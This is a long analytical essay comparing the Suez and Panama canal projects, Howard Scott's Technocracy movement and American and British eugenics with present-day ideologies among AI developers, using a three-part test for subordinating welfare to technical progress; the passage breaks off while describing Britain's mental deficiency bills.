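# What past technocratic ideologies suggest about elite values steering advanced AI development

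## The question, its terms and three explanations of how technical ideas gain power

Several twentieth-century movements, led variously by engineers, biologists or party planners, treated technical progress as a goal that could override the welfare or consent of the people it affected. Some people who now build, fund or regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it should come as fast as possible, that it may rightly take humanity's place, or that people should hand it control of their affairs. Critics compare these views with the older ideologies. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that two such critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, tie one strand of AI optimism to authoritarian politics and to a second wave of eugenics. If the comparison holds, whatever stopped the earlier movements is a fair guide to what might restrain AI companies. If it holds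 only in part, the usefulness of that guide depends on which parts hold.

### Terms

Technocracy means rule by technical experts, or the belief that they should rule because political questions have technical answers. The Technocracy movement, led by Howard Scott, was a North American campaign in the 1930s to have engineers run the economy. Eugenics was a programme to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. High modernism is a later scholar's term for strong confidence that planners can use science to redesign society from above.

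The present-day vocabulary is less settled. Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technical and economic change; its AI branch, effective accelerationism or e/acc, dates from 2022. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans died out. A handover is a deliberate transfer of control over society's direction to AI, with humans surviving under its care. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. A transhumanist can want a longer life and a sharper mind without wanting a handover or a succession. Much of this writing concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking. The AI developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,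 Meta and xAI. A check is a person, institution or event that can stop or change a programme against its sponsors' wishes.

Critics often conflate the belief that experts should rule with the belief that technical progress matters more than the welfare of the people it affects. People who want an independent central bank to set interest rates support some expert rule, usually because they think it serves the public. Effective accelerationists lean towards the second belief instead. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists among their main arguments that everything good comes from growth and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society. Neither argument calls for government by engineers. An objection to one belief may therefore not apply to people who hold only the other.

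### A test in three parts

To say that a programme subordinates welfare to technical progress is to make a charge, and it should take some evidence to make it stick. Three questions can be put to canal builders, economic planners and AI developers alike:

1. Do the promoters measure success in technical terms (earth moved, tonnes produced, model capability) and not by how the people affected fare?
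2. Do those people lack a veto, that is, any practical way to refuse or stop the programme?
3. Do the promoters count those people's losses as an acceptable price, either in so many words or by carrying on once they know of the losses?

The charge stands only if the answer to all three questions is yes, because a yes to any one of them is common in ordinary life. A dam engineer thinks in megawatts, a small child has no veto over a vaccination, and every ministry that builds roads accepts that some people will die on them.

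The question about losses is the hardest to answer because promoters seldom say that others must suffer. More often they deny the suffering or call it temporary. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Power and Progress*, describe elites who persuade themselves that the suffering they cause is "a price well worth paying for progress", especially when those who suffer have no voice. Conduct is usually better evidence of such a belief than speeches. If a writer holds no power, there is no conduct to examine, and we can only ask hypothetically what the writer would permit and who could refuse.

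The test does not measure whether the programme works. As the two canals below show, a great success can meet all three parts and a disastrous failure can fail them.

### Scott's four conditions

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asks why so many well-meant schemes to improve the human condition ended in mass death or ruin. His examples include the collectivisation of Soviet farming, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. He argues that state-led social engineering ends in full-scale disaster only when four elements combine.

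Scott starts with administrative ordering. Officials who want to tax, conscript or help a population must first be able to see it, so they impose fixed surnames, standard measures and land registers. Scott calls the result legibility. His model case is the forestry of late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, which grew out of a habit of seeing a forest as a yearly yield of saleable timber. The fodder, thatch, fruit and medicines that villagers took from the same trees were not counted. In this way a technical measure of success can displace a human one without any malice. Scott adds that the same ordering makes public health and relief for the poor possible.

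The second element is high modernism, which Scott describes as a "muscle-bound" version of confidence in scientific and technical progress that extends to the rational design of social order and the mastery of human nature. He regards it as a faith that borrowed the prestige of science without its scepticism. The other two elements are an authoritarian state willing to use its full coercive power to carry out the design, and a civil society too weak to resist. War, revolution and economic collapse tend to produce both together. In Scott's summary, ordering gives planners the capacity for social engineering, high modernism gives them the desire, the authoritarian state provides the determination, and a broken society leaves little to obstruct them.

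Scott also explains why the schemes failed by their own standards. Any working farm or city depends on practical knowledge that nobody has written down, so planners who suppress that knowledge undermine their own plans. He gives the example of the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production just by following the official rules.

Scott's theory is fairly reassuring for democracies. It predicts that the belief alone would do limited harm, and Scott says the belief could even spur reform in parliamentary countries where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. On his account, someone worried about AI developers should worry less about what their founders write than about whether the developers could acquire, or borrow from a government, the power to override everyone else.

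DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, reads Scott's book as the last stage of the Austrian school economists' long campaign against central planning. If it were only that, it would have little bearing on competing private companies. Scott tried to prevent this reading. He writes that large-scale capitalism imposes uniformity as surely as the state does, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay", and he rejects the inference that markets should run free of politics. But his historical cases are mostly states, and he mostly asserts, rather than shows, that his argument extends to companies.

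*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* makes another complaint, likening the four elements to a list of what makes for the worst wildfires. The joking comparison suggests that the authoritarian state caused most of the damage. That suspicion is hard to dismiss, because Scott's two political conditions nearly always occur together and he himself says they are closely linked. In a shorter statement of the argument, which the Schumacher Center for a New Economics published, Scott merges administrative ordering with high modernism and lists only three elements.

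### Persuasion: Lesseps at Suez and Panama

The economists Acemoglu and Johnson address how promoters get their way when they cannot simply give orders, a problem Scott's theory mostly leaves aside. They start with what they call vision, a shared picture of which problem to solve, how to solve it, and which costs to notice. Whose vision prevails depends on the power to persuade, which has two sources. One is having an idea that spreads because it is simple, comes with a good story and has respected backers. The other is setting the agenda, which means choosing the questions and ruling options in or out. Status helps people set the agenda, which in turn brings them more status. Because people judge competence by prestige and past success, someone who succeeds in one place is believed in another, whether or not their skills carry over.

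Their main case is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. His ideas came from the followers of the social reformer Henri de Saint-Simon, who held that scientific invention drives human progress and that "men of genius" deserve the highest social standing. Saint-Simon also expected the resulting prosperity to reach everyone, so he belongs with the believers in expert leadership who did not mean to sacrifice anybody. After he died in 1825, Prosper Enfantin, a graduate of the elite engineering school École Polytechnique, turned the doctrine into something close to a religion and gathered young engineers around it. They went to Egypt in 1833 hoping to dig a canal, but Egypt's ruler, Mohammed Ali, refused for the rest of his life. According to Bidoun's *Free Love, Funny Costumes and a Canal at Suez*, Lesseps later built on their schemes and borrowed their maps but never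 publicly acknowledged the debt.

Lesseps had access that Enfantin lacked. He had befriended one of Mohammed Ali's sons, Mohammed Said, when Said was a teenager. When Said became viceroy in 1854, Lesseps hurried to Egypt and obtained a 99-year concession. In 1858 he offered 400,000 shares at 500 francs each, slightly more than a year's average income in France. Some 23,000 people, nearly all French, bought shares, and Said took the remaining 177,000.

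Acemoglu and Johnson then describe the workers who dug the canal. From 1861 most were Egyptian peasants whom the government conscripted under the corvée, a system of forced labour on public works. About 60,000 men at a time were on the site or travelling to and from it. They slept in the open desert and earned less than half the market wage, and the company routinely used corporal punishment. Lesseps replied to British critics that "one cannot say that they are exactly forced labor", since they lived better on the canal than at home. In 1864 the French emperor, arbitrating between the company and a new viceroy, allowed the corvée to end on condition that Egypt paid compensation. Lesseps could not hire free workers at wages he could afford. Two French engineers, Paul Borel and Alexandre Lavalley, designed better dredging machines, which dug about three-quarters of the 74 million cubic metres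 of the main canal, mostly between 1867 and 1869. The canal opened in November 1869, and by 1880 the company's shares had more than quadrupled in value.

Suez meets the three-part test about as clearly as any programme could. The promoters counted ships and cubic metres, the peasants could not refuse, and Lesseps knew their living conditions and defended them. The project was also a great success. The end of the corvée suggests that forced labour was a matter of cost and convenience, because engineers found another method once an outside power took it away.

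Ten years later Lesseps proposed a canal through Panama, also at sea level and without locks. He had picked many of the delegates to a congress in Paris in May 1879, where American engineers argued for locks and a route through Nicaragua. Lesseps spoke without notes about the difficulties he had overcome at Suez, and a majority voted for his plan. Afterwards, the estimate of earth to be moved rose from 45 million cubic metres to 75 million, while the expected cost fell from 1.2 billion francs to 847 million, and then to just over 650 million when Lesseps revised it himself during a sea voyage. The French eventually dug at least 50 million cubic metres. The Americans who finished the canal moved another 259 million, even though they didn't try to dig down near sea level.

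Malaria and yellow fever killed an estimated 22,000 people between 1881 and 1889, of whom about 5,000 were French and most of the rest West Indian. Acemoglu and Johnson say that precautions European armies already used in the tropics would have cut the death rate tenfold, but with much less digging each year. Lesseps had heard the warnings in Paris, but he attributed reports of disease to his enemies. Three experts, one of them sent by the French legislature, then independently concluded that a sea-level canal was infeasible. Lesseps agreed to locks in October 1887, a last bond issue failed in December 1888, and the company collapsed, losing about a billion francs of investors' money. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Digging Across Panama* says the venture was known as the century's most spectacular technological and financial failure.

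The disaster in Panama fits the test less neatly than the triumph did. West Indian labourers came for wages and could in principle have stayed at home. Investors and legislators had a real veto and eventually used it, on grounds of money and feasibility, but by then many workers had died. Lesseps was also a diplomat, not a technocrat. He thought most engineers lacked imagination and sought out the ones who agreed with him. The Roots of Progress, a blog that champions technical progress, blames the failure on a diplomat running the project on "sentiment and blind faith". More deference to experts would probably have saved lives, so the story does not work as a warning against technical expertise.

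If the persuasion account is right, harm should be greater when the promoter has more prestige and nobody is able to propose alternatives. It should be worst after a great success. Promoters should also persist even when doing so hurts them, as Lesseps did before dying in disgrace. The remedy would be countervailing power, which Acemoglu and Johnson find in the trade unions, elections and labour laws of nineteenth-century Britain. The account is weak at prediction. Lesseps was as confident about Panama as he had been about Suez, so an observer in 1879 could not have used the account to tell whether the new canal would succeed or fail. It also has trouble explaining ideas that spread without powerful backers, such as those of Saint-Simon, whom few people listened to while he was alive.

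### Competition and profit

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that beliefs mostly justify decisions rather than drive them, a point economists have long debated. Mukand and Rodrik (2018), in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, contrast John Maynard Keynes and Friedrich Hayek, who thought ideas important in their own right, with George Stigler and Gary Becker, whose now more fashionable approach explains policy by interests alone. On the interests-only view, firms and states race to develop technology because their rivals do, and adopt whatever philosophy justifies it. O'Neill and colleagues name competition, profit and speed as the incentives behind AI development, and *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) treats the sidelining of ethics at AI companies as more a structural and organisational matter than an ideological one.

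Allan Dafoe gave perhaps the fullest version of the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, so he was describing pressures on his own employer. An AI developer clearly benefits from the claim that it has no choice, but the argument still deserves an answer. Dafoe said that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that, according to historians, technology only opens, because once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

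His case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the country gathered its gunsmiths in one place, paid them not to make guns, and in time lost the craft. Japan could hold out against a useful weapon for roughly two hundred years because of an accident of geography, the sea. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Some fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending with a government determined to learn all it could from Western industry. Perry's threat set this off, rather than any change of philosophy inside Japan. Competition meant that Japan would change eventually, but the Japanese had a great deal of choice over when.

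Experimental work suggests the same on a much smaller scale. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, to test whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices, and it did so without a doctrine of progress to motivate them. But the experimenters had fixed the prize in advance, and outside the laboratory people have to decide for themselves what winning is worth.

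Fisher and Severini argue that confidence in a coming AI transformation creates the pressure to get there first. A company that expected superintelligence might think almost any risk worth taking for a few months' lead, while one that expected a modest new kind of software would have little reason to take large risks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher claim, that the race between the United States and China began largely as a fiction told in the West by people who profit from it, and that the actual race is between American companies. But it also quotes journalists who found that senior officials under President Biden were blunter about China in private than in public, and judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting there first. Because they spoke this way in private, these officials probably believed in the race and were not just using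 it as a public excuse.

The pure incentives view makes the sharpest predictions of the three accounts. Under the same pressure, companies should behave alike even if their founders hold opposite philosophies. Replacing a leader should change little, while changing the payoffs, through liability law or a treaty, should change a lot. On the persuasion account, replacing the leader matters a great deal, as it did in Panama when the Americans took over and put new people in charge after early setbacks. Scott would look instead at the strength of the surrounding institutions. All three accounts can be partly true of one case, and in Mukand and Rodrik's own model, ideas and interests influence each other. The useful evidence comes from moments when a company's beliefs and profits favor different choices, but such moments are rare.

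### What past cases can show

Writers on this subject tend to choose cases because something went terribly wrong, which limits what the cases can prove. If every known disaster had all four of Scott's conditions, that would be decent support for his claim that the conditions are necessary, since a single disaster without one of them would refute it. But it would not show how often the conditions lead to disaster. Estimating that also requires programmes in which planners had the same confidence and powers but succeeded, for example by providing clean water or ending an epidemic, and books about hubris rarely cover those. An early draft of Scott's book included a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the large American scheme of dams and regional planning, which he calls his country's high-modernist experiment. He cut the chapter to save space, though it would have been the most useful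 one for anyone asking what such ideas do in a democracy.

The cases are also few, and each differs from the others in dozens of ways. The best remedy is to compare cases that are alike in most respects. The French and American attempts to build the Panama Canal come close. They took place on the same isthmus and started with almost the same equipment, but had different leadership and different results. However, the Americans also knew more about how mosquitoes spread disease, from their occupation of Cuba, and could learn from the French failure. How much of their success came from more flexible leadership is therefore a matter of judgement.

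Scholars' conclusions also depend on how closely they look at events. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study technology decision by decision tend to conclude that people's choices and ideas shaped it, while those who study long stretches of history tend to find it following a course that nobody chose. He thinks both groups are seeing something real. Biographies of men like Lesseps will make belief look powerful, and a chart of world energy use will make it look unimportant, so a case study that finds ideology at work is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. *No True Scotland* raises a further doubt about its own collection of premodern societies that took surprising technical paths. They may be a poor guide to the modern era, when rivals watch one another constantly and no sea is wide enough to protect a society from them.

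A single well-documented case can still show that something is possible, for instance that a parliamentary country with a free press can let thousands of people die for a plan its own experts had disowned. Past cases can also show which checks took effect, how late, and on whose behalf. But they cannot establish how likely AI developers are to go the same way, and any probability based on history alone is a guess.

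## The Technocracy movement of the 1930s

Howard Scott's Technocracy movement had a few months of enormous publicity but never won over anyone able to carry out its plan. Lesseps, by contrast, could dig at Suez and Panama because a viceroy and thousands of investors backed him. Technocracy made its case in the depths of the Great Depression, when about a quarter of American workers had no job and faith in both business and government was low. Its failure even under those conditions raises the question of whether the cause was its ideas, its leader or the institutions around it.

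### From Veblen to Columbia University

The movement owed much to the economist Thorstein Veblen. In essays from 1919, collected as *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), he argued that businessmen held back production for the sake of profit and that a council of engineers, which he called a "soviet of technicians", should run industry instead. He did not expect this soon. As Adair (1970) recounts in *The Technocrats 1919-1967*, Veblen thought it would first require a long campaign to explain the industrial system to the public, and solidarity between the technicians and the workers in transport and the main industries.

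Scott took up the research and publicity and mostly neglected the workers. Around 1920 he became chief engineer of the Technical Alliance, a small New York group that studied industrial waste. Its prospectus listed Veblen and the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz, though a colleague of Veblen's wrote that nobody had consulted most of the people it named. Guido Marx, whom Veblen had invited from California to lecture, met Scott and "could not believe he was a trained technician". The Alliance broke up in 1921 after Scott declined to hand over its accounts. In letters printed as *History and Purpose of Technocracy* (1965), Scott later denied that he owed his ideas to Veblen and said he had objected to the soviet of technicians from the start.

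The Depression gave Scott a second chance. Walter Rautenstrauch, who headed industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave him a room there to run an Energy Survey of North America. About three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen set out to chart a century of American production, employment and energy use. By August 1932 they had finished only about 150 of a planned 3,000 charts, but the group was already announcing that unemployment would rise until the economic system collapsed.

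### Energy instead of money

The Technocrats believed that machines had made scarcity unnecessary. They argued that the "price system", their term for any economy that distributes goods through money, preserved scarcity because abundant goods fetch low prices. They proposed to abolish this system. Engineers would first measure all the energy the continent used, then merge its industries into a few large public units, each run by technical experts who had risen through its ranks. Every citizen would receive an equal income as a right, in certificates denominated in energy. Harold Loeb, a writer who joined the cause, predicted that nobody would need to work more than about four hours a day, four days a week.

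To illustrate a purchase with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people use 100 million kilowatt-hours in a year. The planners set aside 40 million to build and maintain plant, and the remaining 60 million go into goods for personal use, so each person receives certificates for 60,000 kilowatt-hours. A shoe factory uses 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a month, counting materials, wear on machinery and transport, and makes 2,500 pairs. Each pair therefore takes 20 kilowatt-hours to make, and a buyer gives up certificates for that amount and has 59,980 left. The shop cannot spend the certificates, because they are cancelled on use. They serve only as a record of the sale, so that the planners know to replace one pair of that size. Unspent certificates expire at the end of the period, so nobody can accumulate capital.

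The scheme's main economic weakness is that an energy price reflects the energy used to make a thing, but not how scarce it is or how badly people want it. If twice as many people want the shoes, the price is still 20. A surgeon's hour uses very little energy, so it would cost almost nothing. J. Kaye Faulkner, the economist to whom Scott wrote his letters, told him that economists' major criticism was the lack of any theory of value or demand. Scott sent two long replies but addressed neither value nor demand. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* adds that energy certificates might merely have replaced one price system with another.

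The movement's proposed state, the Technate, would cover the continent from Panama to the North Pole. The heads of its technical units would run it, without parties or elected politicians. Technocracy Inc.'s *Energy Accounting* (1955) presented buying goods as a substitute for voting, stating that "the only real vote is purchasing power." Consumers could choose which goods to buy, but they could not vote to close a factory or dismiss its director.

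### Seven months of fame

Scott presented early findings to the American Statistical Association in June 1932, and by December newspapers and magazines were covering them heavily. A West Coast publisher sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days. According to Time, the Technocrats said that 4,000 men with the best equipment could have planted the whole 1929 American wheat crop, which would have taken six million men using 1830 methods. Bankers and editors invited Scott to dinner, though none of them could say where he had trained or for whom he had worked.

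Time reported that members of the old Technical Alliance had wrongly believed that Howard Scott, Technocracy's leader, held a doctorate from a technical university in Germany. When the *New York Herald Tribune* looked into his past, it emerged that he had run a small business making paint and floor polish. The historian William Akin, on whom American Heritage relies, found that Scott had little formal education and had held one notable engineering job, at a wartime nitrates project in Muscle Shoals, Alabama. A government investigation had accused him of "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship" there. Engineers did not want to be associated with him. In January 1933, Time's *Science* column quoted the American Engineering Council, which called Technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated".

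On January 13, 1933, Scott tried to answer his critics at the Hotel Pierre in New York, before a national radio audience and 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists. He spoke haltingly and refused to take questions. He also said that "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power", which probably puzzled listeners who had just heard that their society was about to collapse.

Columbia then dropped Scott. Its president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had recently written that any serious study would have to take the group's data into account. Another *Science* item in Time reported that he now said Columbia had no more to do with Technocracy than with the Fourth Dimension. The university's position was awkward to defend because unemployment relief was paying $5,700 a month for the survey. Within days, Rautenstrauch and three other leading members broke with Scott.

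Scott's speech probably gets too much of the blame. Henry Elsner, a sociologist who wrote a doctoral thesis on the movement, sorted controversial articles in the *New York Times* into those for and against it, and Adair reprints his weekly counts. In the three weeks to January 14, 17 of 27 were hostile, as were 21 of 29 in the following two weeks. Opinion in the paper had already turned against the movement before Scott spoke, and his performance made it somewhat worse.

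### Technocracy Incorporated and the Canadian ban

The split produced two rival organisations. Loeb's Continental Committee on Technocracy favoured reform through elected government, while Scott's Technocracy Incorporated prepared for the collapse. The larger membership figures come from unreliable sources. American Heritage suggests the Technocracy clubs may have had as many as a quarter of a million members in early 1933. The Continental Committee claimed 250,000 in a press release that May, a figure Adair considers clearly inflated. Scott kept his organisation's numbers secret even from its members, and still refused to give them to Faulkner in 1964.

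Adair and earlier researchers judge from the number of branches and publications that Technocracy Incorporated peaked between 1938 and 1940. Elsner's incomplete list for 1938 to 1941 has roughly 115 branches. Each needed at least 25 members, so the minimum membership was just under 3,000. The true figure was certainly higher, because some city branches were large and many study groups had no charter. Anton Cebalo's Brooklyn Rail essay *Technocracy 2.0* puts membership in the hundreds of thousands in the late 1930s, but it gives no count and the figure seems doubtful.

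The organisation in these years resembled a sect more than a research group. Members saluted, and many later wore grey suits and drove grey cars. In 1937 their Vancouver magazine estimated that only about three per cent of the continent's people had the brains and training to become Technocrats. Recruits took a long course of study, which seems to have changed their views. A survey in Akron, Ohio, in 1938 and 1939 scored people's sympathy for corporate property from 0 to 32. Technocrats just starting the course averaged 11.9, close to the general public, and those who had finished it averaged 2.9, though some of that gap may be due to sceptics dropping out.

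When Britain declared war on Germany in 1939, Scott telegraphed the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, to oppose conscripting Canadians for any war overseas. In June 1940, members in Saskatchewan announced a plan for "Total Conscription", in which the state would take control of industry and money as well as people. On June 21, the Canadian government banned the organisation. King told Parliament that the organisation's literature showed it aimed to overthrow the government by force. Scott maintained that he had never contemplated force, and blamed the ban on Quebec politicians to whom King had promised that there would be no conscription.

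Scott's denial deserves some weight, but he had given the government reason to worry. A 1934 pamphlet had urged technically trained members to take up "strategic positions in industry" to prepare for the crisis, and hinted that even the Supreme Court would yield to superior force. Scott's accounts of his own history are also unreliable. He told Faulkner that over-enthusiastic members on the Pacific coast were responsible for advertisements asking President Roosevelt to make him Director General of Defense, but Adair quotes a press release of December 31, 1941, from Scott's own headquarters that made the same request.

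The ban worked quickly. Police in Vancouver seized the files, formal meetings stopped, and only one of the Canadian magazines resumed publication after the government lifted the ban in October 1943. But the ban was a crude check, because the government used wartime powers against a group that had published a great deal and, as far as Adair's account shows, attacked nobody. In the United States, the organisation continued to operate freely and declined after 1948.

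### Why the Technocrats never won office

In *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), Akin argues that the Technocrats failed because they never worked out a political theory for bringing about the change they wanted. A comparison with Alberta supports him. The Social Credit movement there had similar economic ideas, which Adair considers no more rational than Scott's, but it ran candidates and won the provincial government in 1935. Scott forbade members to take part in politics and told them to wait, which kept his doctrine intact but gave voters no chance to choose it.

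The doctrine did not survive even among Technocrats who had a route to office. Loeb's committee made alliances freely, and in Washington State most of its members joined a coalition that took over the local Democratic Party. By then they were campaigning on a programme to end poverty, modelled on one from California, that kept little of Technocracy. The Technocrats who entered politics found support for relief and public works, but not for abolishing money and elections.

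Scott's exposure explains why he lost the support of Columbia and the respectable press, which fits Acemoglu and Johnson's view that prestige gives promoters their influence. Nearly all of Scott's prestige came from the university, so he had little left once it withdrew its support. But his exposure does not explain why his organisation was at its largest five years later. Followers who distrusted newspapers and professors may not have cared what either thought of him.

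The failed predictions had even less to do with the collapse of 1933, because the predicted dates had not yet arrived. In 1935 Scott changed his predicted date for the end of the price system from 1940 to 1937, and the Vancouver magazine told readers that "Howard Scott does not guess at things. He knows." The next year the magazine quietly went back to predicting some time before 1940. The organisation kept growing after the price system survived 1937, and membership fell steeply only in the late 1940s, when it had become hard to argue that the system was about to fail.

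The remaining explanation is the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, which gave desperate people help sooner and asked less of them in return. Dafydd Townley, a historian of American politics, notes that the trade unions almost entirely supported it. The New Deal also drew people away from the movement. Howard Scott complained that at least 18 of his former members and associates had taken federal posts, and Loeb ran a government-funded survey of productive capacity. Akin rejects the New Deal as the cause of the decline, and the timing supports him, because the craze collapsed in January 1933 and Roosevelt took office in March. But the New Deal probably helps explain why Technocracy never regained a mass following while unemployment stayed high. James C. Scott's theory also suggests that a movement with high-modernist beliefs but no state behind it would do little harm.

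The Technocrats' plan gives a mixed result on the first part of the test, whether a programme subordinates welfare to technical progress. The Technocrats measured the economy in energy, and Scott wrote that values drawn from culture and the humanities had "little use" in designing a social system. Yet they wanted to use that energy to give everyone a secure income and less toil. The plan clearly meets the second part, because citizens of the Technate would have had no means of refusing it. The early programme does not meet the third part, which concerns losses, because it promised that nobody would be worse off in material terms. But Adair says the wartime version envisaged uniting the continent by force and the "annihilation of minorities" that might object. The Technocrats never held power, so all of this concerns what they would have done with it.

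### Links to the present

Elon Musk, who owns companies that build AI, cars and rockets, is the maternal grandson of Joshua Haldeman, who led the Technocracy branch in Regina, Saskatchewan. Canadian police arrested Haldeman in 1940 for belonging to a banned organisation. Townley thinks Musk is therefore likely to know about Technocracy, and sees an echo of it in his enthusiasm for automation and for cutting bureaucracy. He also points out that Musk's businesses depend on competition and private enterprise, which the Technocrats wanted to replace with central planning. Haldeman's membership is poor evidence of Musk's beliefs, especially since Musk made his fortune in the system Haldeman hoped to abolish.

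The political scientist Henry Farrell traces technocracy's influence through science fiction in *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, a post on his blog Programmable Mutter. Hugo Gernsback, who founded the science fiction magazine *Amazing Stories*, also published a short-lived *Technocracy Review* in 1933. Farrell argues that science fiction and technocracy fused into a vision of limitless energy with engineers in charge, which Silicon Valley inherited through decades of fiction. He sees this vision in the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for technology and, in a gentler form, in the hopes of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

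Fiction has influenced some of these people. Hassabis has called a novel by Iain M. Banks "very formative", but Banks was a Scottish socialist who detested authoritarian rule, so this influence does not trace back to Howard Scott. The rest of Farrell's case relies on similar themes, which people can reach independently. Today's accelerationists also generally dislike the planning that was central to Technocracy. Cebalo, who thinks the old ideas have revived, concedes that today's technology leaders may never have heard of the movement. Evidence of influence would be a decision at an AI company that its leaders explained by Technocratic ideas, or that those ideas explain better than profit or rivalry does, but neither Townley nor Farrell identifies one.

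## Eugenics in the United States and Britain

Unlike Howard Scott, who never persuaded anyone in office to try his plan, the eugenicists won over philanthropists, biologists, legislators and judges, and American institutions eventually sterilised almost 70,000 people. Britain, where eugenics began, never passed a sterilisation law, although much of its elite believed in it too. The movement would be worth studying even if Gebru and Torres were wrong to trace some AI ideologies back to it, because two fairly similar democracies treated it so differently.

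*Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance* (Hansen and King, 2001) reduces eugenics to two beliefs, that blindness, deafness and many kinds of mental illness and disability were mainly hereditary, and that governments could plan the population on that basis. British eugenicists included scientists, upper-class conservatives, civil servants and Fabians, who were gradualist socialists. Their main concern was people whom officials called "feeble-minded" or "mentally defective". These terms covered real disabilities, but officials also stretched them to cover poor people and unmarried mothers.

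### From private money to American law

The American movement started with private money. The Carnegie Institution's *Statement on Eugenics Research* dates the institution's involvement to 1902, when the zoologist Charles Davenport obtained its support for a station to study evolution by experiment. Davenport then interested Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, in human heredity. The DNA Learning Center's archival record *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office* shows that she founded the office in 1910, worked out its policy and paid its costs, and later gave it to the Carnegie Institution with a $500,000 endowment. The Rockefeller Foundation also contributed. The National Park Service says that the office, on Long Island, used flawed research methods but gave eugenics institutional support and prestige. Mainstream American scientists backed the work for some thirty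 years, so a legislator who consulted experts would have heard that eugenics was sound.

Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, according to the medical history journal *Vesalius* (2004), but courts struck down several of the early state laws. In 1922 Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office day to day, published a model law that he hoped would survive a court challenge. His list of people to sterilise included the blind, the deaf and the "dependent", such as orphans and paupers. Virginia's 1924 law drew on the model but applied only to inmates of state institutions with supposedly hereditary conditions.

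Laughlin also testified as an expert before the House Committee on Immigration, telling it in 1920 that a nation's character depended mainly on its "racial qualities". For a study he presented in 1922, he used the 1910 census to calculate how many inmates of state institutions each nationality would have had in proportion to its population. He compared these quotas with the actual numbers on January 1, 1921, and treated most of the excess as a sign of bad heredity. The Department of Labor repeated his finding that the foreign-born made up 14.70 per cent of the population but 20.63 per cent of the inmates. Laughlin said he had made "all logical allowances" for environment, but such a gap could easily come from poverty, poor schooling or prejudice.

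Albert Johnson, the committee's chairman, had campaigned against immigration before he took up eugenics. According to Hansen and King, the eugenicists gave Johnson scientific backing, and in return he gave them an official platform. The Johnson-Reed Act of 1924 limited yearly immigration from each country to two per cent of the number of its people living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Congress kept national quotas until 1965.

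### Buck v. Bell

Virginia's supporters of sterilisation chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen at the time of her trial, as their test case. Buck and her mother were both inmates of the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded, and Buck had an illegitimate daughter. To have Buck sterilised, the superintendent had to petition the institution's own board, notify her and a guardian, and let her attend a hearing. Either side could then appeal to the county court and after that to the state's highest court.

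In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes praised this procedure as scrupulous. He mostly deferred to Virginia's legislature and the trial court on the law itself. The legislature had declared that heredity played an important part in "imbecility", and the trial court had found Buck to be the "probable potential parent of socially inadequate offspring". Holmes said that the justices could not hold as a matter of law that these grounds did not exist. He also argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes, and concluded, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Only Pierce Butler dissented, without giving reasons.

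The procedure that impressed Holmes worked only if someone contested the superintendent's evidence. Paul Lombardo, a legal historian, later showed that Buck's lawyer was a close associate of the law's supporters and barely challenged them. The vaccination comparison was also weak, because a vaccine protects the person who receives it and its benefit to others was well established.

The American programme meets all three parts of the test for subordinating welfare to technical progress. Eugenicists measured success by the hereditary quality of the population, and inmates could not refuse. Holmes met the third part by accepting the loss of welfare, arguing that a state which could ask its best citizens for their lives could surely ask for "these lesser sacrifices". In the same sentence he also denied the loss, adding that the people concerned often did not feel these to be sacrifices.

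Other states copied Virginia's wording. According to Teaching American History's introduction to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Buck v. Bell*, 31 states eventually had sterilisation programmes. California alone sterilised about 20,000 people. Sterilisations increased after the ruling and continued into the 1960s, and North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977.

### Britain's mental deficiency bills

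British eugenicists first sought detention, which would also keep detainees from having children. Winston Churchill was one of the early drafters of what became the Mental Deficiency Act, according to the International Churchill Society (2009). In *Mental Deficiency Act 1913 (UK) and Karl Pearson's Absence*, Joe Cain finds strong evidence that the Eugenics Education Society campaigned for the Act and loudly congratulated itself afterwards.

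The 1912 version required local committees to keep a register of "defectives". Officials could seek to detain anyone on it if they thought depriving that person of the chance to have children was desirable in the interests of the community. The Home Secretary could add grounds by order. A magistrate would commit people for a year, and the authorities could then renew the detention for five years at a time.

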